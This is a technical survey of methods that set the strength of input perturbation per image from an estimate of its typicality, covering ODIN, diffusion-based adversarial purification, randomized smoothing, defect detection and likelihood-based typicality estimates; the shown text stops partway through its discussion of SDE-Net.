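# Choosing how strongly to perturb each input from how typical it is, without retraining the model

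## Input perturbation and the problem with a single strength

Input perturbation means deliberately changing an input before giving it to a trained machine-learning model. In most published work, the input is a photograph and the model is a neural network that classifies it. The change is usually random noise on every pixel or a small calculated adjustment. Perturbation can be useful even though models usually perform best on clean data. The way the output shifts can carry information that the original output lacks, and noise can drown out something that does not belong in the picture.

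Most methods perturb every input with the same strength, which researchers choose by trying a few values and keeping the one with the best average result. A smaller group of methods computes the strength for each input from an estimate of how typical that input is of the training data. This shared approach has no agreed name.

### Why anyone would alter an input

One reason to perturb an input is to check whether the model should classify it at all. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will give one of its ten labels to any image, even television static. Inputs from the distribution that produced the training data are in-distribution, or familiar; all others are out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar. The softmax score is the highest probability that the network assigns to any class. A low score suggests that an input is unfamiliar, but networks often give high scores to nonsense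 inputs too. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced a method called ODIN that makes the scores of the two groups easier to tell apart. It changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the softmax score. This raises the score of almost any image, but it tends to raise the scores of familiar images more. ODIN also rescales the network's outputs by a constant T, the temperature, which further helps separate the two groups. The perturbed copy is used only for this check, and the classifier receives the original version of any image that passes.

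Factory inspectors use perturbation differently, to find defects. They have many pictures of good parts and very few of broken ones, so they train a generative model on the good parts alone, often a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images step by step. The inspector adds noise to a new picture until any defect is hard to see, and the model then removes the noise. Because it was trained only on good parts, the model tends to produce a good part, and the difference between the picture and its reconstruction marks the defect. Tebbe and Tayyub (2024), in *Dynamic Addition of Noise in a Diffusion Model for Anomaly Detection*, inspect industrial parts with a variant of this method. They choose a noise level for each picture, but instead of adding noise they only scale down a compressed version of the picture by the factor for that level, which they found to work better. The ordinary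 version, with noise, is also used on medical images. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) describes an earlier method, AnoDDPM, which noises every image to step 250 of 1,000 and averages five reconstructions.

Perturbation can also undo an attack. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) define an adversarial example in the usual way, as an input x with true label y plus a change δ that is too small to alter what the picture shows but is chosen so that the classifier no longer answers y. The limit on the size of δ is the attacker's budget, which attack papers also write as ε, though it is a different quantity from ODIN's step. Even a tiny budget often brings a modern classifier close to 0% accuracy. Purification counters the attack by adding enough noise to hide δ, removing the noise with a generative model,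 and classifying the result. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) use a diffusion model for this and call the method DiffPure. It works because the noise hides the fine, local pattern of an adversarial perturbation before it hides larger features such as the shape of a dog. They also prove that adding more noise can only bring the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together.

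Stronger attacks have broken many defences that withstood earlier ones, which is why there is interest in certificates. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an input, add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, let the classifier label them all and take the majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain length can change the winning label. This length, the certified radius, grows with σ and with the margin of the vote. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they obtained correct and certified answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. A perturbation of length 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

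### Two scores for a detector

This section uses two measures to report ODIN's results. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn familiar input scores higher than a randomly drawn unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

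Liang and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, on cropped pictures from another collection. ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. But on a second network, tested with resized pictures instead of cropped ones, FPR95 fell from 45.6% to 25.5% while AUROC rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%. Reporting AUROC alone can therefore miss most of the change at the threshold someone would use in practice.

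### Three units of strength

The symbol for perturbation strength is ε, σ or t, depending on the method. ε is the size of the gradient step and is small; Liang and colleagues searched between 0 and 0.004. σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in randomized smoothing, usually 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. t is a position on a diffusion model's noise schedule, so the amount of noise it represents depends on the schedule.

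The standard one comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. To noise an image x to step t, they compute

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The image shrinks a little as the noise comes in. Each step s has a small constant β_s, which rises in a straight line from 0.0001 at step 1 to 0.02 at step 1,000, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the factors (1 − β_s) up to step t. Up to step 50 the β's add up to about 0.029, so ᾱ_50 is close to e^(−0.029), or 0.971, and the noise has a standard deviation of √0.029, about 0.17. Up to step 100 they add up to about 0.109. That makes ᾱ_100 roughly 0.897 and the noise about 0.32.

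These figures are for pixels scaled from −1 to 1. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, the noise at step 100 has a standard deviation of about 41 levels. A common attack budget on CIFAR-10 allows a change of up to 8 levels per pixel, so the defender's noise is much larger than the attacker's perturbation.

Carlini and colleagues give the conversion between t and σ. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so one divides the diffusion noise by the shrinkage, which gives σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t. Someone who starts from a wanted σ picks the step that comes closest, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) spells out. Worked through for a few steps of the linear schedule:

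| Step t | Image multiplied by | Noise standard deviation | Equivalent σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

Smoothing papers scale pixels from 0 to 1, so every σ in the last column must be halved to compare it with theirs. Step 100 then corresponds to about 0.17, so even the lowest customary smoothing level, 0.25, is noisier than what DiffPure typically uses on CIFAR-10.

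### Where one level goes wrong

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which the same noise level is too low for one image and too high for another. They ran DiffPure on CIFAR-10 images, using t = 100 for every image. One attacked image kept too much of its adversarial noise. The classifier labeled another image, of a dog, as a frog after purification at t = 100, but labeled it correctly at t = 60. The purified versions can look identical to a human and still be classified differently.

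This is a neat example, but a few pictures are not a measurement. Sun and colleagues do not say in the caption whether the dog image had been attacked. The noise is random, so another draw at t = 100 might have produced a dog. Whoever found that 60 was the better level for that image knew the right answer, which a deployed system would not know.

The averages support the same conclusion, however. As Nie and colleagues raised t, accuracy on clean images kept falling, while accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell. The best t, on a time scale from 0 to 1, lay between 0.075 and 0.15 for the three kinds of attack they tried, and was highest for an attack that bends the image geometrically. In one of their comparisons, raising the single t from 0.075 to 0.1 increased accuracy on attacked images from 77.4% to 81.4% but lowered it on clean images, which didn't need the protection, from 91.0%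 to 89.0%. Accuracy on attacked images also depends heavily on the attack, and Sun and colleagues measured only 48% for DiffPure under a stronger one.

Suppose an image is a good part plus a defect n. Noising multiplies both by √ᾱ_t, so √ᾱ_t · n of the defect remains when denoising starts. *GLAD* (2024) argues from this term that a larger n needs a smaller ᾱ_t, and so a larger t. In the table, step 100 leaves 95% of the defect's amplitude, and step 250 leaves 72% under more than twice as much noise. That may be enough for a scratch, but Tebbe and Tayyub found that a fixed level could not cover the whole range from small scratches to missing components. Raising the level for every image is a poor solution, because heavy noise also erases sound detail, which the model then has to guess.

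In randomized smoothing, higher noise levels also reduce standard accuracy. The smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0, but only the σ = 1.0 classifier had the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius they list. They state that σ "does not change with the input x". Their proof depends on this because it compares the noise around x with the same noise around a shifted x, so it would not hold as written if σ varied from input to input.

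The case against a single strength is weaker for gradient steps. Liang and colleagues used one ε for each pairing of network and datasets and got large gains.

### A rule in place of a constant

All the per-input methods have the same general form:

strength(x) = rule(typicality estimate of x).

The typicality estimate measures how closely x resembles typical samples from the training distribution. Sun and colleagues use the score norm, a gradient length that tends to be larger for less probable images, and adjust the shared t based on it to set the noise level. Tebbe and Tayyub measure an image's distance from its nearest neighbours in the training set and convert that distance into a fraction of a maximum noise level.

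A fixed strength is the special case in which the rule returns the same number for every input. Sun and colleagues conclude that a per-input strength can reach every purified output that a shared strength can, and others. This is true but proves little, because the wider choice helps only if the rule sets a suitable strength for each input, and it must do so from the input alone.

Training-free methods appeal largely because the operator can leave an existing model alone. Training-free here means only that the weights of the deployed model stay as they are. Plain randomized smoothing doesn't meet even this definition in practice because, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* points out, the classifier first has to learn from noisy or attacked examples. An intermediate version puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, but someone still has to train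 the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues used an off-the-shelf denoiser and classifier and certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. Their comparison of methods marks these three levels with an empty, a half-full and a full circle.

Circles that show only models leave out other things a method may need, such as stored features of the training images, a reference set of clean inputs for judging which typicality values are normal, or constants that someone has to tune.

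| Method | Extra models | Stored data | Constants to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | none | none | temperature T, step ε, threshold |
| Nie and colleagues | pretrained diffusion model | none | one level t |
| Carlini and colleagues | pretrained diffusion model | none | σ |
| Sun and colleagues | pretrained diffusion model, pretrained score network | reference values from 5,000 clean images | shared t, plus a sharpness τ and an offset b |
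| Tebbe and Tayyub | diffusion model trained on normal items, fine-tuned feature extractor | features of the training set | maximum level, number of neighbours, number of bins |

Tebbe and Tayyub's method is hard to judge against the no-retraining condition because their diffusion model is itself the detector, so there is no separate classifier to leave unchanged. Setting the perturbation level for each image adds no training to the diffusion model, but it relies on the fine-tuned features.

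ODIN looks like the least demanding method in the table if the last column is overlooked. Liang and colleagues tuned it on 1,000 images held out from each unfamiliar dataset, then tested it on the rest of the same dataset. An operator has no such sample of the unfamiliar inputs that will arrive in use. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of unfamiliar images for tuning seems to matter little, which partly eases the problem, but the operator still has to find some.

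## Estimating how typical an input is

The obvious estimate of typicality, the input's probability under a model of the training data, often fails, for a reason that can be seen even in the simplest distribution.

### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Suppose that images came from a Gaussian centred on uniform mid-gray, in which every number varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Such images would look like static, but they make the arithmetic easy. If x is the difference between an image and mid-gray, and ‖x‖ is its length, the log-density is

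log p(x) = −1,536 · log 2π − ‖x‖²/2.

The density is highest at the origin, x = 0, which is the plain gray image, but in practice no sample will ever fall near it. ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so ‖x‖ is close to √3,072, or 55.4, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. At that radius the log-density is 1,536 nats lower than at the origin. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, or a factor of e in the density, so the density at the gray image is about 10^667 times the density at an ordinary sample.

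This is because volume grows very quickly with radius in high dimensions. Doubling the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2^3,072, while the density falls only by a factor of 4.5 between radius 1 and radius 2. The growth in volume outweighs the fall in density until the radius reaches about 55, so nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell around that radius. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses the same gray image to introduce the typical set, the region where a distribution's samples tend to fall. An input belongs to this set if −log p(x) is within a small margin ε of the entropy H, the average of −log p over the whole distribution. In the Gaussian example, −log p varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 39 nats. The gray image is about 39 standard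 deviations from the average, but on the high-density side, so a search for low-density inputs would miss it.

Milder cases go wrong in the same way. Fading a sample 10% towards gray raises its log-density by 292 nats, more than seven standard deviations. The faded copy is atypical because its density is higher than that of any sample we are likely to draw.

### Why foreign images can get high likelihoods

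The log-likelihood log p_θ(x) is the log-density that a generative model with weights θ assigns to x. Computing it takes one pass through a suitable model, such as Glow, which maps images invertibly to Gaussian noise, or PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones. The traditional rule, which treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input, can fail. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of house-number photos, than to its own training images, even though its samples never look like house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues also recall that researchers who trained a model on FashionMNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothes, found that an all-black image had the highest density of any input they tried.

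Nalisnick and colleagues conjecture that real models behave like the Gaussian, with the foreign images in a dense region outside the typical set. The all-black image fits this well, but the wider claim is less secure. They note that Choi and colleagues had considered typicality as an explanation and decided that it was not crucial. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) also mentions criticism of the hypothesis, while reporting good results for a measure derived from it. Nalisnick and colleagues' own experiments also show that the likelihoods of two datasets can coincide under one model and differ under another, so the cause can't lie in the data alone.

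Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offer a different explanation, which they found in DNA. They trained a model on sequences from known bacteria and tested whether its likelihoods could pick out unknown ones. The AUROC was only 62.6%. The likelihood turned out to depend heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, a general property that says little about which bacterium it came from. They therefore treat an input as a background part and a meaningful part, with

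p(x) = p · p(meaningful part).

If the background dominates the product, a foreign input with an ordinary background can get a high likelihood.

Their remedy is a second model, trained on copies of the data in which they replace random letters or pixel values, usually at a rate of 10 to 20%. This destroys the specific patterns and leaves the background statistics. The estimate is then the log-likelihood ratio,

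LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x),

where θ₀ denotes the background model. The background terms roughly cancel. An operator needs both models, and has to tune the replacement rate on real or simulated unfamiliar data.

Such remedies may carry over poorly to other models. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) tested several of them using Glow on CIFAR-10, against a mix of photographs from other datasets, adversarially attacked images and noise. The likelihood ratio averaged an AUROC of 41%, worse than guessing, and scored under 1% on noise images, rating nearly all of them as more familiar than real photographs. A correction for image complexity averaged 72% but fell to 5% on pictures of towers. WAIC, which penalises disagreement among several generative models, averaged 71%, and Nalisnick and colleagues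 also could not reproduce its published performance. Osada and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and Ren's group had used a different kind of model for images, so the low averages don't refute the original results. They are still a reason to test any of these corrections on the model at hand before adopting it.

### The typicality test

The test of Nalisnick and colleagues replaces the question of whether the likelihood is high with the question of whether it is close to its usual value. For a batch of M inputs, the statistic is

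ε̂ = | average of −log p_θ(x) over the batch − H |.

Nobody can calculate the entropy H exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it as the average of −log p_θ over the training set. This worked much better than averaging over samples from the model. To set the threshold, the method draws many batches of size M with replacement from held-out familiar images (a bootstrap), computes ε̂ for each batch and uses the 99th percentile. These steps are all done before deployment, and the test itself then requires only one likelihood per input and a sum.

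With Glow as the model, it flagged these shares of batches from foreign datasets, while it wrongly flagged at most 2% of familiar batches:

| Training data | Foreign data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

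A per-input strength has to be set from a single input (M = 1), and the first column shows how quickly the test weakens as the batch shrinks. Averaging over a batch cancels ordinary variation between images, but with one image there is nothing to average. The statistic can still be computed for a single input, but the perfect results for batches of 25 are little evidence of how well it would set a strength.

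Even with larger batches, the typicality test fails on some datasets. Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of faces, gives CIFAR images almost the same distribution of likelihoods as faces, and the CIFAR set as a whole came out closer to the expected value than the CelebA set. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and the foreign data came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the test flagged only about 20% of batches even at M = 150. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) instead measures the size of the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights of each layer of the generative model. This method outperformed the typicality test on most pairings of model and dataset, but it requires a backward pass through the generative model.

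A variant for Glow that takes less computation uses the Gaussian to which the network maps its images. The estimate is |‖z‖ − √d|, the distance from the shell, where z is the image's position in that space and d is the number of dimensions. Osada and colleagues illustrate its weakness with the five-dimensional point (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has exactly the expected length but is a very odd sample. They found the same problem with the mildest version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard way to make small adversarial perturbations. When they split z into two blocks, one was longer than expected and the other shorter, so the total length looked normal. The AUROC for these images was 51%.

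They also used this estimate to set the perturbation strength. Their detector maps an image to z, moves z towards the shell by λ · ((‖z‖ − √d)/√d)², maps it back, and measures how far the result is from the original. With their λ of 50 on CIFAR-10, a familiar image at a normal distance of 0.7 from the shell moves by about 0.008. An image with a ‖z‖ of 63.87, the median under a common strong attack, moves by about 1.16. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, this raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97% compared with mapping back without the shift. It did not help with the mild Carlini–Wagner images, because their estimates are in the normal range and the rule therefore barely moves them.

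### The score norm

In this literature, "score" also means the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input, ∇ₓ log p(x), which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. The score norm is the length of this gradient. A pretrained score network estimates the gradient in one forward pass, without requiring the density itself.

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) proposed the negative score norm as a typicality estimate. The argument is that a dense point outside the typical set must be surrounded by much lower density, so the density changes rapidly around it and the gradient is large. This holds for a narrow spike of density but fails for the Gaussian, whose peak is broad and flat. The Gaussian's score is −x, so the score norm equals the distance from the origin, which is about 55.4 for an ordinary sample and zero for the gray image. The estimate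 would therefore rank the gray image as the most typical input possible, and would rate the sample faded by 10% as more typical than the original.

A low score norm therefore does not show that an input is typical. The 2019 paper reports a related problem in models with an exact likelihood, where the score-norm estimate moved in the opposite direction to the likelihood and neither was reliable.

Still, the score norm does well on adversarial noise, and a slightly more realistic Gaussian, with different variances in different directions, suggests why. A direction with variance v contributes 1/v on average to the squared score norm, so a direction with variance 0.01 contributes a hundred times as much as one with variance 1. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are mostly alike, so the low-variance directions are those of fine, pixel-to-pixel detail. Adding noise in these directions raises the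 norm sharply, while blurring removes variation there and lowers it. If real photographs behave similarly, smooth or nearly blank inputs may be mistaken for typical ones.

The measurements so far concern noise. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) found that attacked images usually had larger score norms than natural ones, except under joint attacks, which take into account the purifier as well as the classifier. It used a threshold on the norm to choose between two noise policies. Sun and colleagues then varied the attacker's budget from zero to 8 brightness levels on a batch of CIFAR-10 images and saw the norm grow with the budget, so the norm can be used as a graded measure. They compared clean and attacked photographs, so their results don't establish how the norm behaves on blank or blurred ones.

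Two other methods avoid treating small values as safe. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) computes the norm at several noise levels and learns where the resulting norms fall for familiar data, using clusters, a density model or nearest neighbours. An unusually small norm can then count against an input, as an unusually large one does. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a ratio, introduced by Barkley and colleagues in 2025, that compares the score with the curvature of the log-density. In the Gaussian example, the squared norm is ‖x‖² and the total curvature, with its sign reversed, is 3,072 everywhere. The two are about equal on the shell, which gives a ratio near 1, but the squared norm falls to 0 at the origin. For other distributions the ratio need not be 1, but in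 practice it is consistent across familiar inputs, so an operator still needs a reference set to find its value.

### Averaging the score over noise levels

Score networks for diffusion models take a noise level as a second input, because the density they describe, p_t, is that of the training images after noising to step t. The score norm depends on which step one enters. Sun and colleagues point out that this is circular, since the right step for an image depends on how far it deviates, which is what the norm is supposed to measure. They use the expected perturbation score instead, an average over steps drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum T:

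EPS(x) = average over t of ∇ₓ log p_t(x).

The typicality estimate is the length of this average. SSNI, a purification method, sets the noise level by comparing that length with the lengths computed for clean reference images. The average includes noise steps up to T = 20, a value taken from earlier work. On the linear schedule, noise at step 20 has a standard deviation of about 10 brightness levels out of 255, so the average covers noise up to roughly the size of a common attack.

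Using the norm at a single step instead of the average still improved accuracy on clean images, but robust accuracy fell. The maximum of 20 is still a constant shared by all images, which the paper lists as a limitation.

Averaging over steps does not solve the gray image problem. Noising a standard Gaussian on a diffusion schedule leaves it a standard Gaussian, because the added noise exactly offsets the shrinkage. The score at the origin, where the gray image lies, is therefore zero at every step, and so is the average.

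The estimate adds little computing time for small images but more for large ones. SSNI raised DiffPure's time per image on one A100 GPU from 3.9 to 4.5 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 9.0 to about 14.5 seconds on ImageNet. The ImageNet increase is about 60%, although Sun and colleagues call the overhead minimal.

### Distance to the training features

Another way to avoid modelling the density is to measure how far an input lies from real training examples. A pretrained network φ turns each image into a list of features, and the estimate is the mean distance to the k nearest stored ones:

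d_k(x) = (1/k) · (‖φ(x) − φ(x₁)‖ + … + ‖φ(x) − φ(x_k)‖),

where x₁ to x_k are the training images whose features lie closest. Some detectors use only the distance to the k-th neighbour. Tebbe and Tayyub use the mean and sort its values into bins.

The method needs the reference features at test time, but it doesn't need a likelihood or a gradient. Storing 768 features for each of 400,000 reference images as 4-byte numbers takes about 1.2 gigabytes, and a plain search compares every query with all the reference images.

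Distances can also mislead in many dimensions. In the Gaussian example, two independent samples are about √6,144, or 78, apart in pixel space, and even the nearest of 50,000 others is about 75 away. The gray image is only about 55 from an ordinary sample, so it would appear closer to the training set than the training images are to one another. Learned features reduce this problem because they usually concentrate the variation in far fewer directions, but an input whose features fall near the average can still look closer than a genuine one. Neighbour distances also cannot detect a small scratch if φ discards it.

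### The model's reaction to a probe

The estimates described so far use a second model or stored features. An operator can also estimate typicality by changing the input slightly and measuring how the deployed network reacts. ODIN's gradient step is a simple version of this.

*The Odds are Odd* (2019) uses random noise to find adversarial examples. Let f_c(x) be the network's raw output, or logit, for class c, and let y be the class it predicts. For every other class z, the measure is

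g_z(x) = average over noise η of [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)].

Adding noise to a clean image shifts the logits in a pattern that can be learned from clean examples. On an attacked image, noise tends to undo the attack, lowering the logit of the predicted class and raising that of another class, often the true one. AdaSCALE, which detects unfamiliar inputs, instead measures how far the network's strongest internal activations shift after a slight change to the pixels.

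Each noisy copy requires one pass through the classifier. The reaction is a property of the classifier and reflects the data only indirectly. The classifier may react strongly to a typical image near the border between two classes and hardly at all to an atypical image deep inside one class's region. An attacker who knows about the probe can also search for a perturbation that keeps the reaction small.

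### What changes with another reference set

Nearly every estimate depends on a finite set of clean images, whether it stores them or only uses their averages. In *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much a detector's output would change with a different set. They kept the feature network frozen, drew 200 new reference sets from the original by sampling with replacement within each class, and recomputed the detector for each set. An input's verdict instability is the standard deviation of its OOD score over these draws.

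The detector they resampled is a simple one. Its score is the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, plus a penalty for inputs unusually close to the overall average. Leaving the penalty aside, the instability is close to

spread of the class in the input's direction / √(number of reference images in the class).

The full formula, with the penalty and no fitted constants, explained between 82% and 97% of the variation in instability across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion photographs. The lesion classes have between 80 and 4,693 reference images, so at equal spread an input assigned to the rarest class has nearly eight times the instability of one assigned to the most common. When Lee and Kang replaced each class's image count with the average count, the share of variation explained fell from 92% to 28%. A rule that sets perturbation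 strength from such a distance would give much less stable strengths for rare classes.

They then compared this instability with 11 common scores. Two estimate how spread out the neighbourhood is, four are distances (including the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour), and five come from the classifier's logits (including ODIN). On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, only the two spread estimates rose with instability, and the other nine fell. The rank correlation between instability and the fifth-neighbour distance was −0.48 on CIFAR-100 and −0.44 on ImageNet. This is because features spread out much more in some directions than in others. Far-off inputs tend to lie in directions where the class varies little, so a new draw of reference images barely moves the class average towards or away from them.

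A large distance is therefore a poor sign that a verdict is uncertain. Lee and Kang removed the inputs with the highest scores and measured the instability of the rest. Across a range of removal rates, choosing by Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread of the features, left instability 3.9% higher than random choice on CIFAR-100, 3.2% higher on ImageNet and 13.1% higher on DermaMNIST. Choosing by the better spread estimate lowered it by 7.0%, 8.8% and 19.7%. Using more reference images reduces instability for every score, but the same scores still do worse than random choice.

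This is less damaging for a strength rule than for a system that abstains, because a rule that perturbs distant inputs most applies its largest strengths where the distance is most reproducible, at least for the detector they studied. They resampled only that detector and used the other scores for comparison. A random draw with replacement leaves out about 37% of the reference images, which shifts a class average slightly but can remove an input's nearest neighbours. The stability of neighbour distances under resampling still needs to be measured. They also stress that a reproducible result can be wrong.

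Their sweep of ODIN's step size ε is one of the few results that connect perturbation strength to this kind of reliability. It gives the rank correlation between ODIN's score and the instability:

| Step size ε | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.273 | −0.221 |
| 0.0005 | −0.227 | −0.159 |
| 0.001 | −0.194 | −0.115 |
| 0.0014 (their default) | −0.179 | −0.087 |
| 0.002 | −0.165 | −0.055 |
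| 0.004 | −0.142 | +0.002 |

A step of 0.004 roughly halves the correlation on CIFAR-100 and removes it on ImageNet. The sweep includes no detection accuracies, and a correlation near zero means only that the score no longer carries information about the instability, so these results give no reason to prefer the larger step.

### The estimates side by side

The costs in this table are those at test time, and the requirements come on top of the deployed model.

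| Estimate | What one computes | Requirements | Cost per input | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | log p_θ(x) | generative model with a computable likelihood | one pass | can rate foreign or blank images above training images |
| Likelihood ratio | log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x) | two generative models, a tuned replacement rate | two passes | below guessing on average in one test with Glow |
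| Typicality test | distance of −log p_θ(x) from its average | generative model, training average, held-out images for the threshold | one pass | weak for very small batches; blind where likelihoods coincide |
| Score norm | ‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖ | score network, reference values, a noise level | one pass | zero at a smooth peak of density; joint attacks |
| Expected perturbation score | length of the score averaged over noise levels | score network, reference values, a maximum level | several passes; about 0.5 s more on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 s on ImageNet in SSNI | also zero at the centre of a Gaussian |
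| Neighbour distance | mean distance to the k nearest training features | feature network, stored features, k | one pass and a search | misses what the features discard; central inputs can look too close |
| Reaction to a probe | change in logits or activations after a small perturbation | clean reference values, a probe strength | one or more extra passes, sometimes a gradient | reflects the classifier's borders as well as typicality |

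## Deciding which inputs to perturb more, and whether to learn the rule

A strength rule needs both a typicality estimate and a decision about which inputs to perturb more. That decision differs between uses.

### The direction depends on the use

Purification and defect inspection need more noise on atypical inputs. Attacks and large defects survive light noise, while heavy noise only removes detail from clean images and defect-free parts. Sun and colleagues, like Tebbe and Tayyub, give atypical inputs more noise and set the level before denoising starts. *GLAD* instead looks for the anomaly during denoising, at the step where the picture and its reconstruction begin to differ.

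Uncertainty estimation also calls for more noise on atypical inputs, but for a different reason. It estimates how far each prediction can be trusted. One way to do this is to run a network several times with random noise inside it and measure how much the answers vary. The noise is there to produce this variation rather than to remove anything, and the variation should be large wherever the network has had little training data.

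A detector that takes a gradient step needs the opposite rule. ODIN's step raises the softmax score, and a high score marks an input as familiar, so familiar inputs should gain the most. With one ε for every image they already tend to, because familiar images usually have larger gradients, as Liang and colleagues found. To a first approximation, the step raises the logarithm of the score S(x) by

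ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Suppose this sum is 10 for a familiar image and 6 for an unfamiliar one. A step of 0.002 raises their log-scores by 0.020 and 0.012, which widens the gap by 0.008. Doubling the step for the unfamiliar image alone raises its log-score by 0.024, and the gap shrinks by 0.004. Doubling it for the familiar image alone widens the gap by 0.028. A designer who copied the purification rule into such a detector would make it worse.

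| Use | Inputs that should get more | Reason | What the wrong direction does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purification | atypical | they may carry an attack that noise has to hide | attacks survive and clean images lose detail |
| Reconstruction | atypical | larger defects need more noise to disappear | defects reappear in the reconstruction, and sound parts look defective |
| Uncertainty estimation | atypical | the spread of the outputs is the measurement | unfamiliar inputs get confident answers |
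| Detection by a gradient step | familiar | the step raises the score that marks an input as familiar | unfamiliar inputs pass |

Choosing ε per input, as in the last row, requires an estimate of how familiar each input is, which is what the detector is meant to determine. In the approximation above, the rule amounts to adding a second detector's result to the first, so it helps only if the estimate is right about some inputs that the softmax score gets wrong.

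On some data, no perturbation helps. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) compares several values of ε for ODIN and two other detectors. With SVHN as the unfamiliar data, a certain ε improved detection, but larger values made every detector worse at spotting familiar images that the classifier had mislabeled. With three other photo datasets as the unfamiliar data, ε = 0 was best for both tasks.

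The table refers to typicality, which the raw estimate does not always follow. A rule that adds more noise as the score norm rises could add almost none to a blurred image. This does little harm in purification if attacks raise the norm, but other uses may need a rule based on how far the norm is from its normal value.

### SDE-Net: a learned strength for each input

A designer can also leave the rule to training. Kong, Sun and Zhang (2020), in *SDE-Net*, trained one network to predict and another to set the noise for each input. They start from residual networks, a common kind of classifier in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer before. They treat the layers as small time steps of a moving system and add random motion to it. The result is a stochastic differential equation, hence the name, and one step of it is

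x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k, t) · Δt + g(x₀) · √Δt · Z_k.

Here x_k is the hidden state (the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer), Δt is the step length, and Z_k is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The drift network f moves the state towards a good prediction, and the diffusion network g sets the strength of the noise. Because g depends only on the starting state x₀, the noise strength for each input is the same at every step. In the image experiments, x₀ is a set of features that an earlier layer computed from the image, so the noise is added to the hidden state, not the pixels.

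The two networks have separate aims:

for f, minimise the average of L(x_T) over the training data;

for g, minimise (average of g(x₀) over the training data) − (average of g(x̃₀) over pseudo-OOD data).

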